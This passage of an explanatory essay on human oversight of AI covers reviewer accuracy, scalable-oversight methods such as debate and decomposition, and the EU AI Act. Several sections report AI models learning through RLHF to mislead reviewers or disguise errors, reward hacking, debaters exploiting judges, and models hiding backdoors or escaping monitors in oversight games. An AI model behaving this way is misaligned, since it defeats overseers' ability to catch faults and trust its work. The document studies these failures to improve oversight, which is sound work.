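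Real reviewers' errors are correlated. *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* (Wolf, Krause and colleagues, 2015) combined 101 radiologists' independent readings of 182 mammograms. The average radiologist flagged 76.2% of the cancers and 33.6% of the healthy cases. When simulated groups of five voted, they flagged 86.1% of the cancers with about the same rate of false alarms. The formula would give 98% if the radiologists' errors were independent, and it gives 86% only if the errors have a correlation of about 0.46. The true correlation may be somewhat lower, because a vote ignores how sure each radiologist was.

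In *Improving face identification with specialist teams*, Balsdon, Summersby and colleagues (2018) averaged ratings instead. Students compared passport photographs with similar faces picked out by software. The researchers measured accuracy as the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. The AUC rose from 0.873 for one person to 0.941 for the average of three, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3.

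Groups do not always beat their best member. Wolf's groups did, but *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* found that groups did so only when their members were similarly skilled. In the illustration, a reviewer one standard deviation above average would catch 59% alone, more than three average reviewers whose errors correlate at 0.4. An employer who knows which reviewers are best may therefore do better to rely on them, but otherwise pooling is safer. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) found that groups of non-specialist doctors even outperformed individual specialists.

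### Choosing the best reviewers

The benefit of choosing reviewers by a test depends on how well the test predicts their work:

gain in *d*′ = *r* × *i* × SD,

where *r* is the correlation between test and job performance, *i* is how many standard deviations above average the chosen people scored, and SD is the spread of *d*′. People in the top tenth score about 1.75 standard deviations above average. If *r* is 0.6, choosing them adds 0.53 to *d*′ and raises the catch to 60%, slightly more than the best training in the example. If *r* is 0.4, the catch is 53%.

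Both correlations are realistic. Balsdon and colleagues found that scores on standard face tests correlated at 0.41 and 0.46 with scores on the passport task a week later, while scores from an earlier session of the passport task itself correlated at 0.60. An employer should therefore test candidates on actual reviewing, with planted faults, rather than on general reasoning or attention.

Selection worked less well than the researchers had hoped. Students who averaged at least one standard deviation above the mean on the first week's face tests later got 77.9% of passport decisions right, compared with 70.5% for all students. Many of them still did worse than average. Averaging three people's judgments improved accuracy more than selection did, and combining the two methods worked best, with an AUC of 0.963.

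If the gains add up in the same way for reviewers of AI, a company could use the better test to select the top tenth of candidates, give them the average debiasing course and average the ratings of three of them. Together, the three would catch about 80% of the faults, compared with 75% without the course. However, the company would have to test about 30 people to find them, and reviewing each output would take three times the labour.

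### How much can people read?

All these figures assume that someone reviews every output. The share that people can review is at most

(reviewers × hours × words read per hour) ÷ (outputs × words per output).

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies and estimated that adults silently read 238 words of English non-fiction a minute. At that speed, reading the 10,000 outputs once would take 350 hours if each is 500 words long and the reviewer looks nothing up. A reviewer who reads for 30 hours a week would get through about 860 of them. If the system produces 10,000 outputs a week and an untrained reviewer chooses which to read at random, they would catch one fault every three weeks.

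In this situation, a second reviewer would double the number of faults caught, while the average debiasing course would increase it by 13%. If graduates of the course also spent 13% longer on each output, they would catch no more faults per week than before. Training could plausibly slow them down that much, since the people Gray and colleagues trained to spot fake faces took nearly twice as long over each face. Having several reviewers read the same outputs also becomes a poor use of time. Three reviewers who read different outputs would catch more than twice as many faults as three who read the same ones and make correlated errors, though they would also raise three times as many false alarms.

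At least one software company is already short of reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed the company as the share of its pull requests written by AI grew to about 90%. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while reviewers rose to only 1.5 times theirs. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%.

Suppose this company's reviewers perform like the one in the illustration, and the pull requests nobody reads are as likely to be faulty as the rest. The share of all faults that people catch would then fall from 35% to 26%. The average debiasing course would raise it only to 30%, and getting back to 35% would take a *g* of about 0.6. In practice, a company may leave its safest changes unread, which would make the loss smaller.

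On public projects, people may check even less. Of the 33,596 agent-written pull requests in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, 61% had no recorded review, and only about 16% had one by a person. Some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment.

Companies increasingly use AI for some of the reviewing. At the company with the 90% share, AI reviewed about 84% of pull requests by the end, up from 19%. But *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which surveyed 2,590 people, found no sign that AI review had removed the difficulty of keeping up. The survey can't show what would have happened without AI, because overwhelmed people may be the most likely to turn to it.

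### Why the average gain may be too optimistic

Studies often measure the average effect of training on people who have more to learn than a professional reviewer does. In the study of intelligence analysts, those with no experience of digital forensics improved by 9.2 percentage points, and those with more than a year's experience improved by 2.0. Each group had only about ten people, so the difference may be due to chance, but it makes sense that people who already know which signs to look for gain less from a lesson about them.

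An average can also hide large differences between kinds of material. The analysts became about 40 points more accurate on portraits but did not improve significantly on any other kind of image. The researchers suggest that the analysts had relied on hands and body proportions, which close-up portraits rarely show, and that the lesson taught them to look for waxy skin and unnatural detail instead. If a course for code reviewers had a similarly uneven effect, its value would depend on whether it helped them spot the dangerous kinds of fault.

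Habits at work may then reduce the gain from training. Yu and colleagues found that approvals of agents' code rose while approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

### When training teaches a model what reviewers miss

When a model learns from reviewers' verdicts, the errors that remain are also harder for those reviewers to catch. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, half obvious and half subtle. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones, or 50 in total. Developers then train the model until it no longer makes the errors that reviewers caught. It now makes 50 errors, 45 of them subtle, and the same reviewers catch only 9, or 18%.

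In this example the reviewers have become no worse, and fewer errors get through than before (41 instead of 50) because their skill has improved the model. But a company that still expected them to catch half of the errors would be badly wrong. The outcome is worse if the model learns to disguise its errors instead of avoiding them, because it then makes just as many errors and more of them get through.

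An early experiment tried to show this happening. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the original model to produce outputs that the second one scores highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared two small models before and after RLHF, one that answered questions about a long passage and one that wrote programs. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge the answers, and ten programming students had ten minutes to judge whether the programs worked. The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, once with ratings of similar answers and once with general preferences from a public website.

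| Task | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific ratings | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models had hardly become more accurate, but people approved their work more often. The share of wrong outputs that reviewers caught fell by 18 to 24 percentage points, about as much as a training gain of 1.0 adds in the illustration. The programming students caught fewer errors even though they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. Its faulty programs were harder to read, so students depended more on their tests. Those programs could also pass every test a student wrote, whereas the untrained model's usually failed the first.

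This evidence is weaker than it first appeared. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) examined the code and found that the software had cut the reading passages so short that 86 to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The model that scored the answers did not see the passage at all. So neither model could learn which answers were right, but the model that answered the questions could still learn to sound convincing.

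Chandna and colleagues reran the version of the experiment that used general preferences, with full passages and a newer model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% with no sign of the original problem. Even when they shortened the passages again, the newer model did not reproduce the original result, which suggests the result was fragile. They did not repeat the tests on people, though, or rerun the other two versions, and they accept that training on human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead. So the original experiment is weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading models.

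The theoretical argument does not depend on that experiment. Bowkis and colleagues apply it to AI agents that research how to make later AI systems safe. Training on human approval removes the mistakes reviewers notice, so most of those that remain are ones reviewers overlook. Agents may also make mistakes that no human colleague would. For example, an agent might put a test for deceptive behaviour in a file whose name reveals its purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer could easily fix this but might never think to check file names. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many errors in AI-written research are still easy to catch, but predict that errors will become harder to catch as agents take on work that is harder to check.

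### One-off gains and moving targets

A training course mostly gives its benefit once, as Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's calibration training did, but the work that reviewers must judge keeps changing. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents' work on real, paid freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

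The index does not measure how hard faults are to find, and an agent that succeeds more often leaves fewer of them. But a reviewer who learned to reject work in 2025, when nearly all of it fell short, would need finer judgment a year later, so a single course cannot prepare reviewers permanently.

### Isn't checking easier than producing?

People can often check work they couldn't have done themselves. Finding the two large primes whose product is a given 200-digit number is extremely hard, but anyone with a calculator program can confirm the answer. A reviewer who couldn't write a sorting program can still see whether its output is in order. If this were true of everything AI produces, a reviewer wouldn't need to be as capable as the system, and a modest gain from training might be enough for a long time.

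It is true of what Bowkis and colleagues call crisp tasks, which have a clear test of success and an answer that experts agree on. Some tasks without a clear test are also easy to judge, such as whether a picture contains a bus. Checking gets much harder when the reviewer has to show that nothing is wrong. A single failed test proves that a program is faulty, but a program can pass a few tests and still have faults. The students in Wen's experiment wrote only a handful of tests per program, while the full set used to decide whether a program worked averaged 34.

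Checking work can also require the same judgment as producing it. Most nineteenth-century physicists accepted that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and they were as well qualified to check the idea as anyone at the time. Experiments and a new theory eventually corrected them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that research on the safety of very advanced AI can't rely on this kind of correction, because the decisive test would be to deploy the system, and a mistake could be catastrophic.

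Finally, a reviewer can check every part of a case correctly and still misjudge the whole. Suppose ten papers each give good evidence that a new model is safe. Together they make a strong case if their possible errors are unrelated, but they may be worth little more than one paper if they all rest on the same mistaken theory of how models behave. A reviewer who checks each paper's experiments and calculations may still find nothing wrong.

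## What can plans for supervising stronger AI assume about the human judge?

In most plans for supervising AI systems more capable than people, other AI systems turn the supervised system's output into smaller or clearer questions, and a person answers those instead of judging the whole output. Developers train the system on the answers, so a plan fails if people often get the questions wrong, or get them wrong in ways the system can learn to exploit.

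Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, asked whether people are good enough for this role and called on psychologists and other social scientists to find out. They suspected that there is a threshold. If a judge will drop a bias when someone points it out, AI help should improve the verdicts. But if the judge welcomes any argument that supports the bias, systems that learn to win the judge's approval will supply such arguments, and the verdicts will get worse. Irving and Askell called the threshold only an intuition and did not know which side of it people were on.

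Irving and Askell hoped that researchers could find or train "superjudges", the equivalent of Tetlock's superforecasters. The forecasting results offer more hope of finding such people than of training them. But the Good Judgment Project could identify its best forecasters because every question eventually had an answer, and overseers of very advanced AI will face questions that nobody can settle independently. A laboratory would have to test judges on questions whose answers it knows, then trust that their skill carries over to questions whose answers it doesn't know. Irving and Askell thought that skill at weighing arguments might carry over between subjects, even though expertise often does not. Most research on transfer is discouraging, though little of it has tested this skill.

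### Critiques

In the simplest method, one AI system criticises another's work before a person judges it. A reviewer who wouldn't have thought to test a program on an empty list can do so in a minute once the critic suggests it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites studies from 2022 and 2024 in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and AI-written code. But critics can report problems that don't exist.

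A critique points out possible faults, so people only have to judge whether they are real. That takes less attention than finding faults, but it still takes expertise, and someone who believes every criticism will reject sound work. The obvious way to train this skill is to have people practise on a mix of real and invented flaws and tell them immediately which are real, because immediate feedback helped people recognise AI-written text. This training would not help with faults the critic missed.

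AI critiques may also make reviewers' opinions more alike. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial in which four people read the same AI critique of a paper submitted to a machine learning conference and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The conference's reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Closer agreement isn't necessarily a sign of reliability, because four people who rely on one critique are likely to miss the same faults. One paper and four raters can't establish much, but people also corrected fewer AI errors when they had AI help, which strengthens the case for having reviewers record their own view before seeing the AI's.

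### Debate

In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers, and a person reads the exchange and picks the winner. Developers reward the winning system, so both systems learn to convince the judge. This is meant to favor honesty because each side can expose the other's lies. In Irving and Askell's example, someone asks where to go on holiday, and one system recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an express passport service takes only two weeks. The person can check this even if they hadn't thought of passports.

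A debate judge has to follow both arguments and give up a prior belief when the better argument goes against it. This is hard to teach, since confirmation bias hardly changed in the debiasing courses Swaryandini reviewed. The judge also has to understand the question. In an informal debate about theoretical computer science run by Irving and Askell, a lay judge believed the liar because of a simple misunderstanding, which the honest debater didn't know about and so never corrected. Irving and Askell fixed the problem in the next debate by letting the judge ask questions. A short course could teach judges to restate the question in their own words before they decide.

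*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the early experiments on debate. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer questions about long texts. But in 2023 Michael and colleagues let debaters read a text that the judge could not see, and found that debate worked better than consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong. In 2024 Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong AI models also helped weaker judges who could not see the text, and that making the debaters more persuasive improved the results. But Kenton and colleagues found that when debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

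These results suggest that debate helps mainly by passing on information. That would be useful to an overseer who has no time to read everything, but less so to one who has read all the code and cannot follow it.

Carro and colleagues wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. They recruited non-experts, about half of whom held a false belief about the topic. Someone who thought supersonic airliners had never existed, for example, would tend to pick the false statement about American policy towards them. Each person chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

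| Method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, people judging alone | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, people about to join a discussion group | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| – the same people after the discussion | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% is statistically significant, but it probably overstates the effect of debate. Guessing would give 50%, and the other groups of individuals started close to that, so some of the rise may be regression to the mean. The final score is 53 right answers out of 92, and guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The 63% scored by people who were about to join a discussion is better evidence that debate helps, because it is clearly above chance. Even so, more than a third of them chose the wrong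 statement after reading the case for the right one.

Confident judges were right more often. Among the people who read debates, 61% were right overall, compared with 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. Developers could therefore give more weight to confident verdicts, which makes calibration a useful skill in a judge. Weighting votes by confidence gave the best result in the table, although Carro and colleagues calculated both voting results by regrouping people they had already tested. Discussion did not improve the results. AISI's research agenda lists confidence weighting and discussion among its ideas for researchers to test, and these findings are early evidence for confidence weighting and against discussion.

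Nobody had trained Carro's debaters to beat these judges. In real use, developers would reward debaters for winning, and the debaters would have many thousands of attempts to find a judge's weak points. Carro and colleagues cite two 2026 experiments that trained AI models through debate. Kenton and colleagues found that this led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on AI feedback. Reward hacking is when a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. Wells and colleagues used a weaker AI model as the judge and got better answers to mathematics problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. An untrained person's score on a single debate is therefore a poor guide to how that person would do against a system that had practised on them.

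### Breaking a task into parts

Decomposition means splitting a hard question into easier ones, having people answer those, and combining the answers. Several proposals use it, including iterated amplification, in which people break questions down and developers train a model to give answers consistent with the parts. Debate can also work this way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that submits a large change to a program. A second system claims that one function returns the wrong value. The first system traces the function step by step, and the second disputes a step that uses a software library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company runs a different version. A person then only has to check which version the company runs.

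Almost any careful programmer could do that. But some questions are harder to divide into such simple parts. One example, from Bowkis and colleagues, is deciding how much an experiment on one model reveals about whether another is secretly pursuing its own goals. This is only one part of a safety assessment, but experts may well disagree about it. Bowkis and colleagues still think decomposition is useful if people can judge each part better than the whole, but they consider it an open question whether they can in AI safety research.

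Decomposition can magnify small differences in judges' accuracy. Suppose a conclusion depends on 20 parts, and a person judges each part correctly 95% of the time, with unrelated errors. The chance that all 20 verdicts are right is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. Training that halved the error rate would raise that chance to 0.975²⁰, or 60%. This is one of the strongest arguments for training judges, although few courses halve anyone's errors. Debate avoids the problem by asking the person about only the disputed part, but the result then depends on the debaters disputing the right part.

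### A flaw that nobody can find

An honest debater sometimes can't identify the specific flaw in a dishonest argument. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime. The opponent runs a quick test, which proves that the number is not prime but does not reveal its factors. The dishonest debater then divides all the possible factors into a thousand ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false but cannot say which, because finding a factor would take far too long. A judge who sides with whoever avoids a specific refutation will therefore pick the dishonest debater.

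Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. In this example the judge could run the quick test too, but most disputes about AI-written research have no such test. The problem appeared in experiments with human debaters that Barnes described in 2020, so it does not require superhuman skill. Training the judge would not solve it, because even the expert on the honest side can't point to the flaw. A judge could reject any argument that is too complicated to check, but would then also reject some that are true.

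Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a more precise version of that refusal, called prover-estimator debate. One AI system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. Another, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. The prover must then pick one probability and say whether it is too high or too low. The two debate that smaller claim in the same way, and continue until they reach a question that a person can answer. If the prover's argument contains a flaw that neither system can find, the estimator can give low probabilities, and the prover can't reliably show that any of them is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without much more computing power.

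A drawback of the method is that it rejects some true claims, because it accepts only stable arguments, whose conclusions change little when the probabilities of their parts change slightly. If a case requires 20 independent parts to all be true, it has an 82% chance of being right when each part is 99% likely, but only a 36% chance when each is 95% likely. Few people can tell 99% from 95% in a matter of judgment, so an argument that depends on the difference does not deserve much trust.

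The person judging a prover-estimator debate doesn't have to estimate probabilities or follow the whole argument, but the proof assumes that they answer the final questions correctly. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues have shown in theory that systematic errors by the judge could let a dishonest debater win, and that a diverse jury might reduce this risk. The method is also new, and AISI says that nobody has tested it in practice. An early version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which three of the researchers found and corrected.

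### What a better judge buys as the gap widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how quickly oversight fails as AI systems pull ahead of their overseers. They had AI models play games against each other. In one, a model hid a backdoor in a program and another, usually weaker, had to spot it. They rated players on the Elo scale used in chess, on which

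chance that the overseer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(*gap*/400)),

where *gap* is the number of points by which the other player's rating exceeds the overseer's.

"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" estimates that oversight of a system 400 Elo points ahead of its overseer in general ability would succeed 10.0% of the time in the backdoor game, 9.4% in a simulated escape, 13.5% in the party game Mafia and 51.7% in debate. The debate figure is close to chance, since a judge who picked sides at random would be right half the time. These estimates allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. A longer chain narrows the gap at each step, but every step has to succeed.

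The same formula gives a rough estimate of what training could add. In the earlier illustration, the average debiasing course raised the share of faults that a reviewer caught from 39% to 44%, and a much better course (*g* = 1.0) raised it to 59%. Those gains equal about 36 and 139 Elo points.

| AI's lead at the task, in Elo points | Untrained judge succeeds | After the average course | After the better course |
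|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 55% | 69% |
| 200 | 24% | 28% | 41% |
| 400 | 9% | 11% | 18% |
| 800 | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.2% |

Training helps most when the judge and the AI are closely matched. When the AI is 800 points ahead, the judge still fails about 98% of the time, even after the better course. The benefit of the average course disappears once the AI improves by another 36 points.

All of Engels' overseers were AI models, so there is no direct evidence that people's success falls along the same curve. The games also show that a more capable opponent isn't always harder to oversee, and that how the game works can matter as much as the gap in capability between the players. Stronger debaters won no more often than weaker ones, while stronger judges did better. In the backdoor game, stronger models wrote more backdoors that worked, but the working ones were no harder to spot.

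### Who should do the judging?

Some researchers want to invest in better human judges. Finding a few excellent ones would cost a laboratory far less than training a large AI model. The results on selecting forecasters and averaging several people's judgments support this plan better than the results of most courses. The doubts Bowkis and colleagues raise are a good reason not to rely on better judges alone, but better judges could still improve oversight of the easier work that AI systems mostly do now.

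Others would rather change the question until ordinary experts can answer it. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, start from the fact that specialists can often rule out an answer without knowing the right one. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but can be sure that it isn't heart disease. For each multiple-choice question, their method picks one option at random and asks a specialist in that field whether it is correct. Among the questions where the specialist says no, let *q* be the share in which the AI also avoided that option. If each question has *K* options, then

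estimated accuracy of the AI = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2).

With four options and a *q* of 0.9, the AI's accuracy is about 70%. This test needs almost four times as many questions as a test with known answers to be equally precise. It also requires specialists who are reliable in their own fields and a complete list of options, and few safety questions meet those requirements. But it shows that, with a clever design, people can provide useful supervision of a task they could not do themselves.

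A third group would hand more of the judging to AI, which is cheap and does not get tired. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) found in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* that, after debates about COVID-19, AI judges given human profiles were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for people. Several AI judges were also far more accurate than people in Carro and colleagues' study, but the facts were probably in the models' training data. Debate did not reliably help these AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

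Adding more AI judges does not help much if they all make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that errors by copies of one small model were correlated at 0.94 or higher. Seven such copies are little better than one judge, according to the formula for averaging reviewers. Errors by copies of a stronger model were correlated at about 0.7, still well above the 0.3 to 0.5 estimated earlier for people comparing faces or reading mammograms. People may therefore be useful on a panel even when each is less accurate than the AI, because they make different mistakes. Someone also has to decide which AI judge to trust, so the problem of supervising AI remains.

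Finally, some people think that no arrangement of judges will be good enough in time, and that developers should slow down. Bodkin and colleagues want developers to pause whenever they can't explain their own work to auditors. Irving and Askell make a related point about individual decisions, that people can usually delay a possibly catastrophic one and gather more evidence. The main objections to a pause are that it postpones the benefits of AI and may fail if competitors carry on. It would also have to be used to improve oversight, or oversight would be no better afterward. A few people hope to make humans more intelligent through genetics or brain implants. The best-supported way to raise intelligence so far is schooling, which works far too slowly to keep up with AI.

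These positions are more compatible than they seem, because a laboratory could select its judges by testing them, give them narrower questions, let AI handle the routine cases, and refuse to proceed when the judges can't reach a confident answer. The remaining disagreement is about how often the judges will be unable to reach one.

### What the law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act already contains assumptions about human judges. Article 14 requires that people who oversee high-risk AI systems be able to understand the systems and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article specifies how many errors a competent overseer should catch or how to measure this.

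*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) says that effective oversight requires organisations to choose and train particular people, and it gives equal weight to the tools, time and authority those people have. Without these, an organisation can hold overseers responsible for harm they have no power to prevent.

The evidence on training suggests that the Act's demand for competence is reasonable, because technical education can supply it. The provision on automation bias is much weaker, because awareness alone does little. In the life-support simulation, most of the students who had only heard a warning still failed to notice the first fault that the automated aid missed. A company could show its staff an hour of slides about automation bias, record their attendance, and still have overseers who approve almost anything.

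Testing overseers' performance would be more useful than recording their attendance at training. Regulators could ask companies to report how many planted faults their overseers catch and how much sound work they reject, and to repeat the test whenever the AI system changes substantially. Some companies would find that their overseers miss most of the faults even after good training. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that effective oversight may sometimes be beyond human ability. In those cases more training would not make the system safe to use, and the company would have to restrict what the system can do or not use it at all.
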